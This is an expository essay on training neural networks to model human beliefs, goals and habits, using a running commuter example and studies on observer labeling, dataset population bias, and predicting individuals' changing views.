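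The early training matters more in situations that the human data don't cover. Oh and Gobet compared models of different sizes before and after training on human choices. Before this training, the larger of two models from one family, with a tenfold difference in size, had a loss 0.062 lower on the experiments used in training and 0.118 lower on new ones. Afterwards, its lead shrank to 0.014 on the familiar experiments but was still 0.104 on the new ones. The new experiments were also much harder. All 14 models trained on human choices beat the best model without that training on the familiar experiments, but only 3 did so on the new ones.

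The same could well happen to an expectation of rationality, though that is different from size. Suppose a network is trained first on simulated commuters who always take the best road, and then on real commuters on ordinary mornings. It will learn how many real commuters stay on the long road. But if that road is never closed in the human data, the second stage doesn't correct the network's predictions about a closure, and it may still predict that commuters will take the best road left open. That prediction is often right, since most people do find another way when their road is closed. But if people in this situation usually queue at the barrier for an hour out of habit, the network will confidently predict that they turn round.

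## What human traces leave undetermined

A record of a commuter's walks shows where they went and when, but not what they wanted or whether they knew about a shorter route. Such records can correct a network's expectations about movement. However, behaviour alone cannot identify goals, so a network that attributes goals and beliefs to people has to learn them from another source.

### Labels for other people's minds

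ToMnet's belief labels came from its simulated agents' own reports. Rabinowitz and colleagues write that this method "will likely not scale in its current form", partly because people reveal far less of what they believe than the agents did. Another reason is that nobody can record all of a person's beliefs. The agents reported only where they believed four objects and a marked square were, but a commuter has beliefs about roadworks, opening hours and the weather, any of which could explain a detour.

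Training on behaviour doesn't make up for missing belief labels, because a network can often predict behaviour without representing beliefs. When Doering and colleagues removed the part of their network that inferred beliefs, its accuracy at predicting destinations changed by less than one percentage point. In *Learning mental states estimation through self-observation* (2024), a network that also learned to predict beliefs was at most 1.9 percentage points better at predicting others' behaviour (69.5% against 67.6%), and the advantage faded with more training examples.

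Researchers who study real people have three main substitutes for a simulator's labels. They can assign a person's goal, ask the person to report their own mental states, or have observers judge those states.

An experimenter who tells a participant to reach the café by the shortest route knows the goal, and so can label a detour as an error. Assigning a goal can also expose habits. Gershman and colleagues cite research in which people walked through a virtual maze nine times, after which most of them overlooked half of the shortcuts that became available. But because the experimenter chose the goal, such data can show how people pursue a goal, but not what they want in everyday life.

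Self-reports can cover a person's own goals. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that people's access to their own minds, though biased and noisy, might provide enough data to learn from. In *MindCraft*, Bara, CH-Wang and Chai (2021) collected data of this general kind from pairs of people working together in the game Minecraft, recording what the partners believed about the world and each other as they worked. Recording beliefs at the time gives people less opportunity to revise them afterwards, but asking can also change the answer. For example, asking a commuter "Do you know about the short road?" tells them that the road exists.

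People may also be wrong about why they act. Li and colleagues asked people to rate their opinions and the reasons for them, and warn that participants may simplify or rationalise. They asked the same questions again two weeks later, but this measures whether the answers are consistent, not whether they are true. A commuter who takes a route out of habit but says "I like the trees" both times would pass this check.

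Observers' labels are the easiest to collect for behaviour that has already been recorded. For *PSI* (2021), 74 people watched videos of 196 encounters between a car and a pedestrian. They judged, frame by frame, whether the pedestrian intended to cross in front of the car, and gave their reasons whenever their judgement changed. Each person labelled at least 45 videos, so the average video has about 17 sets of labels. These labels are good evidence of how people interpret pedestrians, which a driver needs to know, but observers can agree and still be wrong about what the pedestrian intended.

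### How observers put the assumption back

Observers tend to expect others to act efficiently, and a network can learn this expectation from their labels even if it trains only on data from real people. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* notes that inverse planning models can closely match how observers infer beliefs, preferences and even habits. A network trained on observers' labels may therefore learn to imitate an inverse planner.

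Suppose 100 commuters keep taking a long road after a shorter one opens. Sixty do it from habit, 30 don't know about the short road, and 10 like the trees on the long one. The observers who label the recordings never consider habit, so they split the 60 habitual commuters in the same ratio as the rest, labeling 45 as unaware of the short road and 15 as liking the trees. When the council announces the new road to everyone, the 30 who didn't know about it switch.

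| | Don't know the short road | Like the trees | Habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reasons before the announcement | 30 | 10 | 60 |
| Observers' labels before the announcement | 75 | 25 | 0 |
| True reasons of those who stay afterwards | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Observers' labels for those who stay afterwards | 0 | 70 | 0 |

A network trained on these recordings and labels can learn from the real behaviour to predict correctly that 30% of the commuters will switch. But it will also learn from the labels to treat every remaining error as a preference, so it will infer that everyone who stays loves trees, which is false for 60 of the 70.

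Human observers do better than this, though they share the tendency. Gershman and colleagues showed 264 people a map on which an agent took the same route home from work either twice or eight times. Then a shortcut opened. Of those who had seen two trips, 94% predicted that the agent would take it, as did 86% of those who had seen eight. The researchers conclude that people tended to "over-apply" the principle of rational action. After learning that the agent had kept to the old route, 43% of the first group and 57% of the second explained this with words such as "habit", "routine" or "familiar".

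Annotators should therefore see a long history and what the person did next before labeling anything. Offering habit as a possible answer may also help. In another experiment by Gershman and colleagues, the question mentioned habit, and people gave the old route a probability of about 30% after five trips, compared with 15% after eight trips in the first experiment. But the two experiments differed in other ways, and even after 20 trips the estimate stayed below 50%.

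The wording of the question also matters because asking for a reason invites a rational explanation. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes research in which giving someone's reason for an action means naming the beliefs and desires that made it sensible to them, which presupposes that they acted intentionally and rationally. An annotator asked for the commuter's reason for taking the long road is therefore already looking for a justification. Asking "What led the commuter to go that way?" leaves more room for habit. Replacing the annotators with a language model wouldn't remove the problem, since Liu and colleagues found that such models, like people, assume that others act rationally.

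Doering and colleagues propose getting some labels from events instead. If a person changes route only after a public announcement, they probably didn't know about the alternative before. In the example, this would correctly identify the 30 uninformed commuters without asking anyone for an opinion. They expect such signals to be noisy for any one person but potentially useful across many. They have not yet tested this on real walkers, and an announcement cannot separate the habitual commuters from those who like the trees.

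### Which people the records come from

Even correct labels describe only the people in the records. Suppose half of a city's commuters use a navigation app. When a shorter road opens, 10% of the app's users and 50% of the other commuters keep using the old one, or 30% of all commuters. A network trained on the app's records will learn the 10% rate, and more records from the same app will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 30%.

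Thomas, Straub and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*, found a difference of this kind between two collections of people's choices among gambles. One came from laboratory experiments in which 446 students at two Israeli universities faced 150 problems. The other came from 14,711 people in the United States who did the task online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs. Bourgin, Peterson and their colleagues trained their networks on the online collection, which is far larger. The online experiment closely copied the laboratory format.

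Thomas and colleagues trained the same kind of network on each collection and tested each network on both. The networks predicted what share of people would pick each gamble. Both started from the predictions of BEAST, the theory of human choice that Bourgin and colleagues used. The table converts their results into typical errors, in percentage points.

| Network | Error on laboratory choices | Error on online choices |
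|---|---|---|
| Trained on laboratory choices | 7 | 17 |
| Trained on online choices | 12 | 10 |
| Trained on laboratory choices, with added noise | 12 | 12 |

Each network did better on the population it had learned from. Simpler statistical methods showed the same pattern, so it was probably not specific to neural networks. Training on the larger collection also didn't produce a model that worked equally well for both groups.

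To find the cause, Thomas and colleagues looked at which gambles the two networks disagreed about. The basic amounts and probabilities explained only 12% of the variation in their disagreement. Adding simple comparisons, such as the difference in expected value, raised this to 49%. The networks disagreed most when one gamble was clearly better.

The clearest cases are pairs of gambles in which one stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching any given sum and a better chance of reaching some. In one example, the first gamble pays $96 with a probability of 90%, $14 with 5% and $12 with 5%. The second pays $96 with a probability of 85%, $90 with 5% and $12 with 10%. The first is more likely to pay $96 and more likely to pay at least $14, and it is at least as likely to reach any other amount. In such problems, the share of people choosing the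 better gamble was mostly between 84% and 100% in the laboratory and between 62% and 97% online.

Thomas and colleagues reproduced much of the difference by adding noise to the laboratory network. Their model treats 27.6% of the online participants as guessing. For everyone else, it multiplies the log odds of each choice, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 0.62. If the laboratory network predicts that 95% of people will choose the better gamble, this multiplication lowers the prediction to 86%, and including the guessers lowers it to 76%. In Boltzmann choice between two options, the log odds equal β times the difference in value, so multiplying them by 0.62 is equivalent to lowering β by 38%.

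The added noise closed more than half of the gap between the two networks on the online choices. This is good evidence that much of the difference was random, although the researchers had fitted the two noise settings to online data. The result doesn't show which group is more typical of people in general. Thomas and colleagues cite work in which laboratory participants often failed to follow instructions and online workers did better on a similar attention check.

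Human data therefore don't show a single level of rationality. A network trained on data from the students would predict that almost everyone takes a clearly better option, while one trained on data from the online workers would predict that many people don't. Either prediction might not hold for commuters, who have more at stake than a small bonus and more practice at the task.

The best remedy is to test a network on a second population and model how the two populations differ, as Thomas and colleagues did. In the city with the navigation app, a modest sample of commuters who don't use it would show that half of them keep to the old road. They make up half of all commuters, so the corrected estimate is 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 50% = 30%. This correction requires some records from commuters who don't use the app, because the app's own data doesn't show how they behave.

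### Averages that fit nobody

Even the correct figure of 30% can describe very different cities. Every commuter might take the long road on 30% of mornings, or 30% of commuters might always take it while the rest never do. Thomas and colleagues point out that their data contain only the proportion of people who chose each gamble, so a network trained on those data cannot distinguish the two cases. They recommend recording each person's decisions in order. A network with memory could then learn to predict a commuter's next choice from earlier ones. After seeing someone take the long road once, it would keep the probability of their taking it again at 30% in the first city and raise it to 100% in the second.

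Li and colleagues measured how much such personal information helps predict an individual's opinions in their *HugAgent* test. The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy when given different kinds of information about the person.

| Basis for the prediction | Current views | Views after new information |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic details only | 58.5% | 39.8% |
| The person's answers on a different topic | 58.6% | 44.6% |
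| The person's answers on the same topic | 74.7% | 63.1% |
| Always the most common answer, without a model | 65.8% | 58.2% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 84.8% | 85.7% |

A person's own history on the same topic helped GPT-4o a lot. Another person's answers on that topic did not help, leaving accuracy on changed views at 39.3%. So GPT-4o was using something specific to the individual, but it could transfer little of this to other topics. If the same is true of routes, a record of someone's walks to the café may be of little use in predicting how they choose a train.

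Predicting the most common answer worked surprisingly well, partly because the scoring of changed views allowed near misses. However, this method got the direction of a change right in only 18% of cases, compared with 82% for GPT-4o. An average can therefore look like a decent model of individuals if the test doesn't include predicting who will change.

The models' main weakness was in predicting that a view would change at all. On health care, GPT-4o correctly predicted whether a view would change only 49% of the time, although it was right about the direction of change 89% of the time. Li and colleagues describe the models as biased towards no change. One would not expect this bias from a model built on the assumption that people respond rationally to every new fact, so human data can leave a network with errors that have little to do with an inherited assumption of rationality.

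Adding more of a person's interview helped with current views by about 5 points but changed accuracy on new information by no more than 1 point. Recording people when something changes may be a better remedy. We learn more about the commuter from one morning after the announcement than from another month of ordinary walks. The evidence from *HugAgent* is limited because Li and colleagues kept fewer than half of their participants after quality checks, and the two-week comparison included only 13 people.

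### Reproducing an error and recognising one

A network can predict that the habitual commuter will walk the long road again tomorrow without representing that choice as an error. To represent the error, it must also represent that the short road would serve the commuter's own goals better. Similarly, a network trained on the online gamblers' choices can correctly predict that a quarter of people will pick the worse gamble without representing that it is worse.

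Mistakes are easy to recognize when everyone knows the goal. Researchers can calculate that one gamble dominates another because they assume that people prefer more money, and chess programs can identify blunders because both players are trying to win. In both cases, the rules of the task set the standard of success, and records of human choices show only how often people fall short of it. No such rule determines whether the commuter should care about trees.

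To make the distinction, a system needs to track an agent's original goal, current goal, plan and action separately, as the model of Alanqary and colleagues does. For the agent that stacked "paer", the original goal is still "pear" and the current one is a corrupted copy. A network that only predicts the next block does not need to represent two goals. People made the distinction in these experiments, but they had a list of five possible words, and "paer" was not on it. An observer of real commuters has no complete list of possible goals.

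Animal experiments offer a way to identify habits without such a list. Gershman and colleagues describe a study in which rats learned to press a lever for food. The experimenter then made the food unattractive by pairing it with illness, away from the lever. Rats with moderate training stopped pressing, but rats with extensive training kept pressing even though they no longer wanted the food. Cutting down the trees would test the commuter in the same way, since someone who took the long road for the trees should then switch.

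This inference still depends on the assumption that a tree-lover is rational enough to stop going out of their way once the trees are gone, but that is much weaker than assuming every walk is efficient. Other clues can support the inference. Gershman and colleagues report that planning takes longer than acting from habit, and that people rely more on habit when their memory is occupied. So a commuter who walks past the turning without slowing down while on the phone is probably not weighing up the two roads.

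Even strong evidence of habit doesn't show whether the commuter is making an error, because the habit may save more effort than it wastes. Two commuters could have walked the old route identically, but one may be annoyed to learn how much time they have lost, while the other may be happy to keep the route because it leaves them free to think about something else.
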